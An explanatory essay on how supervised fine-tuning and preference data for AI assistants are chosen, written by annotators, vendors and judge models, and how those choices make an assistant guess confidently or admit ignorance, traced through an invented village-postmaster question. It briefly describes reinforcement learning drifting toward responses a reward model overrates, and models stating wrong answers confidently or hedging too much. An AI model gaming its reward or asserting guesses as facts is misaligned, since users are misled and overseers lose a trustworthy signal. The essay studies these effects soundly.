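# Supervised fine-tuning data: who selects the examples and what they are rewarded for

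## From web text to assistant: the training stages and the data each one uses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce chosen responses to prompts. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the web. After SFT, developers usually run one or more rounds of reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants are all trained in some version of this sequence. Laboratory staff, paid annotators, users and, increasingly, other models supply the examples and judgements for the later stages. Their choices affect whether an assistant that doesn't know an answer presents a guess as fact or admits that it is unsure, and it isn't obvious that any of them has a reason to reward the admission.

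Suppose a user asks who ran the post office in Marlow Fen, a small invented village, in 1931. The answer, Edith Garner, appears on a single local-history page. Every stage of training affects the model's reply.

### Pretraining and the base model

Pretraining code splits text that nobody has labeled into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is about 0.7 when the probability is 50% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

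Pretraining produces a base model. It continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as a quiz sheet would. Lambert also shows what two real models wrote when given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gave the right name and then went on to Jeb Bush, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gave the name and the dates of office in two sentences and stopped.

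A base model that was trained on the local-history page once may retain little of it. Given the words "In 1931 the Marlow Fen post office was run by", it might give Edith Garner a probability of 3% and spread the rest over other names that suit an English village. That spread is a kind of uncertainty, but the output is a single name drawn from it, with nothing to mark the name as a guess. "I don't know" is an unlikely continuation, since a writer who starts a sentence that way normally has a name to finish it with. If the prompt is a forum thread full of "no idea, sorry", though, another "no idea" becomes quite probable.

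### Confidence in numbers and in words

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 90% confidence on 50 of them and 60% on the other 50. If it gets 45 of the first group and 30 of the second right, it is perfectly calibrated. A second model that also gets 75 right but states 90% confidence every time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The two models are equally accurate, but only the first model's stated confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

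Assistants express confidence through wording and seldom state percentages unless a user asks. Weakeners, such as "I think" or "possibly", lower the confidence that a response expresses, and strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", raise it. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A hedged answer and an abstention both admit uncertainty, but a hedged answer such as "I think it was Edith Garner" also gives the user a name to look up. A model can admit uncertainty too often. If it abstains on every question, it never states a falsehood but is useless, and if it puts "I think" in front of the capital of France, it understates how reliably it can answer.

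### Demonstrations

For SFT, developers collect demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the purpose as teaching the model to follow instructions and format its responses well. Special markers in the text show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The loss is the one from pretraining with a single change, which *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's book, calls prompt masking: the code leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce responses and not to predict what users will ask. For a prompt $x$ and a chosen response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

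$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to a token after the prompt and the response so far.

This formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true or whether the model could have produced it before. Suppose an annotator finds the local-history page and writes "Edith Garner". As the model's probability for the name rises from 3% to 50%, the loss on it falls from 3.5 to 0.7. If the annotator had written "I don't know" or a wrong name, training would make that answer more likely in the same way. The effect on other obscure questions is harder to predict. The model might learn the fact about Marlow Fen, or it might learn to give a name whenever a user asks a "who" question.

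### Comparisons and the reward model

A demonstration gives the model one response to copy but cannot mark any response as bad. Comparisons supply that information, because an annotator reads two or more responses to a prompt and records which is better. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, comparisons are also practical to collect because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

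The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of that length yields 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained a reward model, which started as a copy of the SFT model with its final layer removed and returned a single number for any prompt and response. The link between scores and choices is a formula that *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with Lambert's book, credits to Bradley and Terry (1952). The probability that an annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

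$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives the preferred response a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other response's.

Only the difference between scores matters here, so the reward model learns which of the displayed responses was preferred. Lambert notes that the preferred response often isn't correct in any wider sense, and every response in a comparison may be wrong. *Lecture 8* adds that human preferences have many dimensions, which the method reduces to one number. That number has to reflect correctness, tone, length and confidence together.

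An annotator might see four responses to the Marlow Fen question: two wrong names stated flatly, a third wrong name after "I think", and "I don't know". An annotator who knows the names are wrong has good reason to rank "I don't know" first. One who can't check them may prefer a confident wrong name because it looks more helpful, and the reward model then learns to score abstention below a confident error. The comparisons may also include few abstentions. Most of the responses that OpenAI's annotators compared came from SFT models, and if an SFT model almost never abstains, the reward model has few examples from which to learn how to score an abstention.

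### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to use. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts probability towards responses that scored well. With no restraint, this process tends to find responses that the reward model overrates, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Averaged over prompts and over the model's own responses, the quantity to maximise is

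$$r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm is zero for a response that the new model and the SFT model find equally likely, and it grows as the new model comes to favour that response. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets it chase the score. (The main InstructGPT models also kept training on some pretraining text, which limited their losses on standard benchmarks.)

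The penalty makes the last stage depend on the demonstrations. If training reached the exact maximum of this objective, the odds between two responses $a$ and $b$ would be

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{RL}}(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(b \mid x)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x,a) - r_\phi(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the SFT model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1% and a particular wrong name 20%, and the reward model scores the abstention one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds shift by a factor of 7.4, and the wrong name is still almost three times as likely. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is 148, and the abstention is about seven times as likely as the wrong name. So reinforcement learning can make a reply common again after SFT has made it rare, but only if the reward model scores it clearly higher and the penalty is weak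 enough. Actual training also stops short of the maximum, and it can't reward a reply that the model never produces.

InstructGPT's results on this point are mixed. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, its base model. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were not certain, those trained with reinforcement learning leaned more than GPT-3 towards true but uninformative replies. The prompt told them to abstain, so this is weaker evidence than abstention by default would be. Ouyang and colleagues also list long, hedging answers to simple questions among the model's faults, so the same training method could produce too much hedging as well as too little.

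### How much data each stage uses

The stages differ greatly in size. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full recipe for a 16-billion-parameter model that AMD trained from scratch. The table compares this model with InstructGPT and Tülu 3, for which Lambert gives rounded figures.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) | Instella-MoE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
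| Pretraining | started from GPT-3 | started from Llama 3.1 | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Demonstrations | about 13,000 | about 1 million | about 2.9 million |
| Comparisons | 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 responses each | about 1 million pairs | 150,000 pairs |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 31,000 | about 10,000 | 29,800 |

The last row understates the work in that stage because the model answers each prompt many times. Instella-MoE's 1,400-step run used 512 responses per step, or roughly 717,000 in total.

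*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the training data of two open models in tokens, so the stages can be compared. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage and 45 billion in all later stages. SmolLM3 used 11.2 trillion tokens before the assistant stages and 37.5 billion unique tokens in them. For both models, the chosen examples make up less than 1% of the tokens.

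The stages after the base model take a larger share of the computing than of the data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training the base version of their 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days and the rest of the training took about 9. By Lambert's account, DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% as many processor hours as its pretraining, and that share has been rising since.

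*LIMA*, a paper Lambert quotes, argues that so few examples can change a model so much because it gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and the later stages only teach it which style and format to use with users. Lambert thinks this is partly right. A few thousand demonstrations do change a model's manner and its scores on chat benchmarks, but reinforcement learning on mathematics also raises scores on much harder reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change in style. On either view, it should be easy to change how often a model writes "I think". Getting it to write "I think" on the right questions is harder, because that depends on what the model retained from the trillions of tokens in pretraining.

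### Where the stages now overlap

The three-step recipe of 2022 is still the usual way to explain the process, but current pipelines depart from it. Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Instella-MoE was trained this way, on pairs that each contained one response from a large model and one from a much smaller model, with no annotator choosing between them.

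A larger change is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sorts the later stages by what each one teaches: SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste from a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgement from a program, such as a unit test. The program usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the stored answer is "Edith Garner", the program would give "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong name, unless its designers also scored confidence.

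Two practices in this newer training can affect how a model handles obscure questions. Developers sometimes drop the penalty for drifting from the SFT model, so that model's way of responding has less influence on the result. They may also filter the prompts. The runs in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) had no drift penalty and used only tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Those were coding, search and similar tasks, but applied to factual questions, the same filter would remove most of those a model can never answer, which are the ones where it should abstain.

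Developers now also use selected examples before SFT. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into a stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and SFT, to prepare the model for later training. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA mixed synthetic SFT-style examples into pretraining itself. Web-crawl text, some of it also synthetic, made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion pretraining tokens and about 38% of the last 5 trillion. So "base model" no longer means a model trained only on raw web text.

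One of NVIDIA's new pretraining sets resembles the Marlow Fen case. To build it, NVIDIA gave a language model factual statements from wiki articles, along with their context, and had it turn each statement into a short-answer or multiple-choice question. Adding this data to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training raised its score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 40.24 to 50.16. That gain is useful, but every question was written from a statement that already contained its answer, so a model trained on the set gets a lot of practice answering obscure questions and none declining them.

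## Who decides what goes into the data

By choosing the source statements, NVIDIA determined much of what a model could learn from those questions before anyone judged a response. Selecting the examples involves at least six such decisions, which different people usually make. Most laboratories buy human work from data vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators. A guideline is a set of written instructions for annotators on what counts as a good response.

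| Decision | Who usually makes it | What it could change for the Marlow Fen question |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts to use | Users, through what they ask, and laboratory staff, through what they keep | Whether the data include questions that the model can't answer |
| What the guideline requires | Laboratory staff, in agreement with the vendor | Whether "I don't know" counts as a good response or a failed one |
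| Whom to hire | The vendor, to the laboratory's requirements | Whether anyone on the project would think to look for a local-history page |
| How to write or rank the responses | Annotators and, increasingly, models | Which reply comes first |
| Whether a response passes review | Vendor or laboratory staff, often for a sample only | Whether anyone notices a wrong name |
| What goes into the final mixture | Laboratory staff | How rare abstentions are among all the other examples |

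The laboratory and the vendor make several of these decisions together. In a typical contract for comparisons, as Lambert describes it, the two sides first agree on a guideline, which can be an intricate document full of corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers the work in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and laboratory staff expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches. Vendors also have a limited supply of annotators, so a laboratory that wants mathematics or coding has to book them weeks ahead. Their availability therefore partly influences which prompts get expert attention.

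A vendor can also add its own rules. After a list of trusted and banned websites leaked from Surge AI, one of Anthropic's vendors, Anthropic said it had no knowledge of the list. The vendor had reportedly drawn it up independently, according to Tom's Guide (*Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*). Such a list could matter a lot for obscure facts. If it left out small local-history pages, an annotator might be unable to confirm Edith Garner's name, and the laboratory might never learn why.

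Users mostly influence the data through their prompts, but some also judge responses. Lambert shows an early version of ChatGPT in which users could choose the better of two responses, and a research demo with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Developers may train on these judgments or use them only to compare models. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. Someone who has put an opinion into a question may favour the response that agrees with it. Having a second person judge would reduce that risk but make long conversations impractical, because the writer would have to wait for a verdict before continuing.

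The decision about the mixture comes last and can undo the others. If annotators wrote 2,000 good demonstrations of abstention, these would make up 15% of a set the size of InstructGPT's, which had about 13,000 demonstrations, but only 0.07% of the 2.9 million used for Instella-MoE. Laboratory staff can also leave them out. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on human data that never reaches a final model, and considers this a normal cost of the business.

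### InstructGPT's annotators and prompts

OpenAI published an unusually full account of these decisions for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor. They kept the team small so that they could talk with the contractors often.

Candidates first took a four-part screening test. They flagged prompts and responses that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and the researchers compared these flags with their own. Candidates also ranked several responses to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers again checked for agreement with their own rankings. The candidates wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, they stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive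 speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team that could together cover many groups.

The researchers looked for 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written responses, but these cutoffs were soft and the final choice was subjective. The test favoured people whose judgement already resembled that of OpenAI's researchers, especially on sensitive content. It did not specifically assess whether people could check an obscure fact or tell a justified "I don't know" from an evasive one. The ranking exercise may have measured some of this skill, but only to the extent that the researchers rewarded it in their own rankings.

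The prompts came from two groups, in very different proportions at each stage:

| Training set | Prompts written by annotators | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Annotators wrote 89% of the prompts for the demonstrations. OpenAI had few others to use for the first model because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, which it wasn't good at following. Some annotators made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. Others wrote an instruction with several worked examples, or wrote prompts to match uses that customers had described when they applied for access. The researchers built several training examples from a single instruction by sampling different sets of its worked examples, so the annotators' 11,295 prompts came from a smaller number of distinct instructions.

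Whoever writes the prompt also shapes the response. Across the training and validation sets, the median demonstration was 18 tokens long for annotators' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. A request to label a tweet as positive or negative needs only a one-word answer, so the annotator can't use it to show how an assistant should explain what it doesn't know.

Once a first model could follow instructions, customers supplied most of the prompts through the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models. OpenAI alerted users there that it might train on their prompts. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information and kept at most about 200 prompts per customer. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks.

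These customers mainly wanted text. Requests to generate something made up 45.6% of the comparison prompts, and open questions, which would include the Marlow Fen question, made up 12.4%. Annotators could shrink that category further, since the researchers generally told them to skip an evaluation if they lacked the expertise for it. This sensible rule keeps guesses out of the data, but it may also remove many of the comparisons in which "I don't know" is the better answer. An annotator who can't find out who ran the post office in 1931 would skip the question, and the reward model would learn nothing from it.

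### How far the annotators agreed

The contract annotators who produced training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, with a margin of 1.5 points, which the paper calls quite high for such a complex task. Researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries had agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the annotators were about as consistent as the people who instructed them.

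Most comparisons had only one annotator, because a second opinion would have cost more. A rough calculation shows how much disagreement this left in the data. Suppose that every comparison is a choice between two responses, that most annotators would favour one of them, and that each annotator independently picks that one with probability $p$. Two annotators agree if both pick it or if neither does, so

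$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726$$

which gives $p \approx 0.84$. On these assumptions, about one label in six goes against what most of the team would have chosen, and with a single annotator nobody sees the conflict. The true share depends on how disagreement clusters. If it falls mostly on a few hard prompts, those prompts have labels close to a coin toss and the rest are cleaner. I'd expect obscure factual questions to be among the hard ones, but the overall rate can't settle that.

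Ouyang and colleagues ran two tests of whether the results depended on these people. For the first, they hired other annotators from the same vendors. These held-out annotators took no screening test and produced no training data, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators did. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the training annotators. The screening test therefore seems unlikely to have produced the consensus, although the two groups may not have judged the same material.

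The second test measured how well reward models predicted the choices of annotators they weren't trained on. The researchers split the training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the comparisons from four groups, and tested them on the fifth. They repeated this with each group left out in turn, using three random seeds. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small gap of 2.8 points means the models had mostly learned preferences that the annotators shared and only a little about individuals.

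Both results are good evidence that OpenAI could have swapped one of its annotators for another without much effect. They are weaker evidence about anyone else, because all five groups in the second test had passed the same screening and worked from the same guideline, and even the held-out annotators came through the same vendors. Agreement also doesn't show that the annotators were right. If everyone on the team preferred the same confident wrong name for Marlow Fen, the agreement rate would go up.

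### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the preferences of their annotators, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had also aligned it to their own preferences, and by proxy to OpenAI's, since they wrote the guideline and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Through the prompts, they had aligned it to what customers, and sometimes the customers' own users, found valuable. The interests of customers and their users can conflict. For example, a customer may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which isn't necessarily what those people want. The researchers did not argue that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they noted that the customers didn't represent everyone the models would affect.

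This answer is candid, but it lists the three groups as if each had contributed a share. Their power was quite unequal, since some could overrule others.

Ouyang and colleagues could overrule their annotators on any general matter. They chose annotators partly for agreeing with them, and they wrote the rules and changed them during the project. One rule put helpfulness above truthfulness for the training data, and the researchers reversed that priority for the final evaluations. Annotators could ask questions, and the researchers amended confusing or inconsistent instructions. But they describe no way for annotators to reject a rule they thought wrong.

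For a single comparison, nearly the opposite was true. An annotator's ranking usually went into the data without a second opinion, and no researcher could have read more than a fraction of the rankings for 33,000 prompts. If 40 annotators had shared the work equally, each would have ranked responses to about 830 prompts. An annotator who habitually ranked confident answers first would have affected 2.5% of the comparisons, too few to steer the reward model alone. A habit shared by most of the team would have steered it, even if the guideline didn't support that habit.

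Customers supplied 80% of the comparison prompts and all the prompts for reinforcement learning, but they had almost no say in what counted as a good response. The annotators who ranked the responses had to infer what each customer wanted from the prompt alone, without seeing where the customer would use the response. A customer who preferred "I don't know" to a guess about Marlow Fen could not influence the ranking. The researchers could filter out any prompt they chose.

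OpenAI's researchers set the general policy on uncertainty. They told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of what one knows. The annotators largely decided for themselves whether to follow that policy on a given question.

The researchers also cautioned that when annotators disagree, their average preference may be the wrong target. For text that particularly affects a minority group, for example, they suggested giving more weight to annotators from that group. They also proposed training models that different groups could adapt to their own preferences. Either change would also require the laboratory to decide whose preferences count for which prompts.

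### What later developers disclosed

In its Llama 2 paper (2023), Meta reported collecting 27,540 demonstrations and more than a million comparisons of its own. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses. Meta collected the comparisons in 14 stages, which Lambert cites as an example of successive batches visibly improving a model. Meta also found that different vendors and annotation platforms could lead to markedly different model performance, so the choice of vendor can affect the model's behaviour as well as the cost.

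For Llama 3 (2024), annotators still compared responses and could also edit the better one to improve it, but the model itself generated most of the responses used for supervised fine-tuning, with a reward model picking the best of several attempts. Meta published the proportions of this mixture too: about 53% general English, 21% reasoning and tool use, 15% code, and smaller shares of exam-style questions, other languages and long documents. An outsider can see from these proportions which skills Meta emphasised, but not how many of the general English responses admitted uncertainty.

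The Allen Institute for AI released the prompts, responses, mixture and code for Tülu 3 (2024), so anyone can search the demonstrations for "I don't know" and count the results. GPT-4o, a language model, made most of the judgements in Tülu 3's comparisons. Instella-MoE (2026) used no human annotators for its comparisons.

Collecting human comparisons is expensive and hard to organise, and Lambert reports that many new teams avoid it by using judgements from models or reward models that someone else has trained. Vendors' standard contracts also often forbid buyers to release the data. The largest recent sets of human comparisons released by a model developer are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data and its collection methods. Outsiders can therefore inspect the selection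 process most closely where paid annotators were least involved.

### What frontier laboratories no longer publish

The developers of the leading commercial models disclose far less than OpenAI did in 2022. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items. Three of these concern new data made by people: the main sources of the data, the instructions the developer gave, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The companies averaged 31% on the 12 items about how they acquire data, which include these three. IBM scored 100% on the 12 items, Google and Meta 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8%, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI 0%.

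OpenAI's single point was for naming its web crawler. Its submission for the model o3 appears in the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. There, OpenAI mentioned data from "human trainers and researchers" in a general sentence about sources, but wrote "Not disclosed" for each of the three items on human-made data. Wan and colleagues generally gave the point to a company that clearly stated that a contract forbade disclosure, so confidentiality clauses in vendors' contracts wouldn't fully explain these answers.

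Anthropic did not submit a report, so the index team searched its public documents. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a passage on data acquisition that lists the sources for Claude 4 as web text, third-party data, data-labeling services, paid contractors, users who had opted in and Anthropic's own staff. The passage does not identify any vendors or give amounts. Anthropic has also written that human trainers review Claude's responses during training and reinforce the better and safer ones, but this statement does not specify how many trainers there are or what they look for.

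Companies are much more willing to publish how a model should behave. They averaged 67% on the four items about policies for model behaviour, with Anthropic scoring 100% and OpenAI 75%. But these policies aren't guidelines for annotators. A company can publish the principle that its model should admit uncertainty while a vendor's instructions, or the lack of any, lead annotators to prefer a confident guess. Outsiders who can't see the annotator guidelines can't compare them with the published policy.

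The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret because the team had replaced more than half of the 100 items and made others stricter. A clearer sign is that fewer companies took part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the team approached in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Even a developer with a full score has to disclose only the instructions that it gave its vendor. Rules that the vendor added, as Surge AI reportedly did with its list of websites, could stay private.

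Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Providers must follow a template that the European Commission describes as a "common minimal baseline" (*Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, 2025). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

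Five days later, AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The group graded 38 of the 39 summaries it had found. By its own scoring method, most earned a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. It thought another 20 models should have had a summary but did not. Its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and the EU's AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied.

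OpenAI's public summaries give little detail about human-made data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the subject in two sentences, which state that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the models on a wide variety of tasks, and that experienced professionals, for example, made data that represent real knowledge work. The same two sentences appear in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), from five weeks earlier. Neither summary names a vendor or gives the number of annotators, their guidelines or the share of their work in the training mixture. OpenAI was more specific about its synthetic data, naming GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources for GPT-6 Astra.

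Better compliance would only partly help. The template has separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data, and OpenAI put its commissioned human work under "Other sources of data". The law is mainly meant to help people exercise rights such as copyright and data protection, for which the origin of a text matters more than the instructions behind it. A provider could fill in every field accurately without revealing whether it told its annotators to prefer "I don't know" to a guess.

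## When models write, judge and filter the examples

For InstructGPT, people wrote every demonstration and ranked every set of responses. Language models can now do both jobs, and developers also use them to write prompts, discard weak examples and choose training examples from pools of several million. A judge model scores, compares or filters responses in place of a person. It can apply one standard to every example at little cost, so how it treats "I don't know" can affect the whole training set.

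### Prompts and answers from a few human seeds

An influential early method was *Self-Instruct*, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues published in 2022. They started with a pool of 175 tasks written by people and ran a loop:

1. A program drew eight instructions from the pool, mostly human-written ones, and put them in a prompt.
2. GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions.
3. The program discarded instructions that closely resembled existing ones or that a text model couldn't carry out, and added the rest to the pool.
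4. GPT-3 wrote an answer to each new instruction.

The loop produced about 52,000 instructions. After training on this data, GPT-3 scored 33 points higher on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, close to an early InstructGPT model. But in the 200 examples the researchers checked, 92% of the instructions described a valid task and only 58% of the answers were correct. The loop filtered out instructions that weren't new but never checked whether the answers were true. If it had generated the Marlow Fen question, a guessed name would probably have gone into the training data.

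Developers now often have a stronger model write training examples for a weaker one. This makes more of the answers correct, but it can also pass on traits that nobody chose. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss model, describes a keyword filter that removed names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" from the examples, so that Apertus would not copy other models' style or misstate its own origin. The model's developers also read samples from the datasets they were considering and treated made-up facts in synthetic answers as a warning sign.

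Some methods have a model rewrite demonstrations to resemble what the student, the model in training, would write anyway. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of these. In one, the rewriting model receives the reference answer and reconstructs valid reasoning that leads to it. This probably helps in mathematics, where the goal is to learn the reasoning. It would be risky for an obscure fact, because the finished demonstration reads as though the model had recalled the answer without being shown it.

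### Keeping the best of many attempts

Rejection sampling starts with several responses to the same prompt. A program, reward model or judge model scores them, and only the best goes into the training set. If the scorer has the right answer and each attempt is right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that gives "Edith Garner" a probability of 3% has a 62% chance of producing the name at least once in 32 attempts. Ordinary rejection sampling would then keep the correct response, which states the name without hedging, and discard the rest. The discarded responses were good evidence that the model was guessing, and a developer could instead use them to build examples of abstention.

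Without a stored answer to check against, the result depends on which responses the scorer rates highly. *LFM2 Technical Report* (Liquid AI, 2025) describes how the company built comparisons for LFM2, a family of small models for phones and laptops. For each of about a million conversations, the SFT model wrote five responses, and a jury of language models scored them together with any responses already in the data. The highest-scoring response was labeled preferred and the lowest-scoring rejected. After further filtering, about 700,000 conversations remained.

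"I don't know" can be selected only if it is among the candidate responses. The Apertus developers may have made that more likely. For prompts without an ideological dispute, they collected two responses from each of five open models, one with default settings and one with a prompt that encouraged the model to be truthful, helpful or honest, with one of these qualities picked at random. They added ten responses from Apertus itself. For training, they chose one response that scored above all ten of Apertus's own and one that scored below most of them.

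A model told to be honest might well abstain on the Marlow Fen question, so the developers could get an abstention without paying anyone to write it. But they used an existing reward model, trained on 26 million comparisons from a mixed human and AI pipeline, to judge which responses were good, so any bias it had against abstention would directly affect the selection.

### How LFM2's judge models filtered demonstrations

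Most of LFM2's models trained on about 5.39 million demonstrations from 67 sources. At one minute each, reading them all would take a person roughly 45 years of full-time work. Liquid AI therefore had people examine a subset of each candidate dataset and decide whether it was good and varied enough to use. Several judge models then scored the answers in the accepted datasets for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The cut-off varied by source. Curated private datasets needed little filtering, while some open ones lost many more examples.

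Further filters removed malformed examples, clichés, duplicates and text that overlapped with benchmarks. Removing examples with similar meanings cut the data the most. Another step removed "refusal patterns or unhelpful responses". This makes sense for a small model that shouldn't turn down harmless requests, but Liquid AI does not list the patterns. If they included phrases such as "I don't have information about", the filter would remove honest abstentions along with needless refusals. The judge models could also have removed honest abstentions earlier, because a truthful "I don't know" is accurate but may score poorly on helpfulness.

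Liquid AI also used models to order the training examples. It had twelve language models attempt questions with checkable answers and ranked each question's ease by the share of models that answered correctly. It then trained another model to predict this ranking from the prompt, and ordered the training examples from easier to harder. This measure doesn't distinguish a difficult proof from an obscure fact, such as who ran a village post office, because few models get either right. More reasoning could help a model solve the proof, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

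### Small sets chosen for quality, difficulty and diversity

Other researchers have tried to find out how few examples are enough. *LIMA* (2023) used 1,000 demonstrations, 750 from online forums and how-to articles and 250 written by the researchers. People did most of this selection. Two projects in 2025 applied the same idea to reasoning but relied much more on models.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with about 59,000 questions and a Gemini model's worked answers to them. They removed badly formatted examples, had two Qwen models attempt the remaining questions, and dropped those that either model solved. A third model sorted the rest by subject, and the researchers sampled across subjects, favouring longer reasoning, until they had 1,000. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, a model trained on these 1,000 examples scored 50%, compared with 37% for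 one trained on 1,000 random examples and 53% for one trained on all 59,000. The gap between the selected set and the full set is a single problem. The advantage over random selection is four problems, which is still weak evidence.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 57% on the same competition after training on 817 examples. Both projects started from Qwen models that already had a lot of mathematical training, so the results show how few examples can bring out an existing ability, but not that so few could teach it from scratch.

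If the difficulty filter in *s1* were applied to factual questions, it would keep those that other models fail and pair them with full answers, even though a model should often abstain on such questions. *s1* put more weight on the reasoning than on the final answers, and only a little over half of the answers in its 1,000 examples were correct. A model trained on such a set sees hard questions answered at length and with confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

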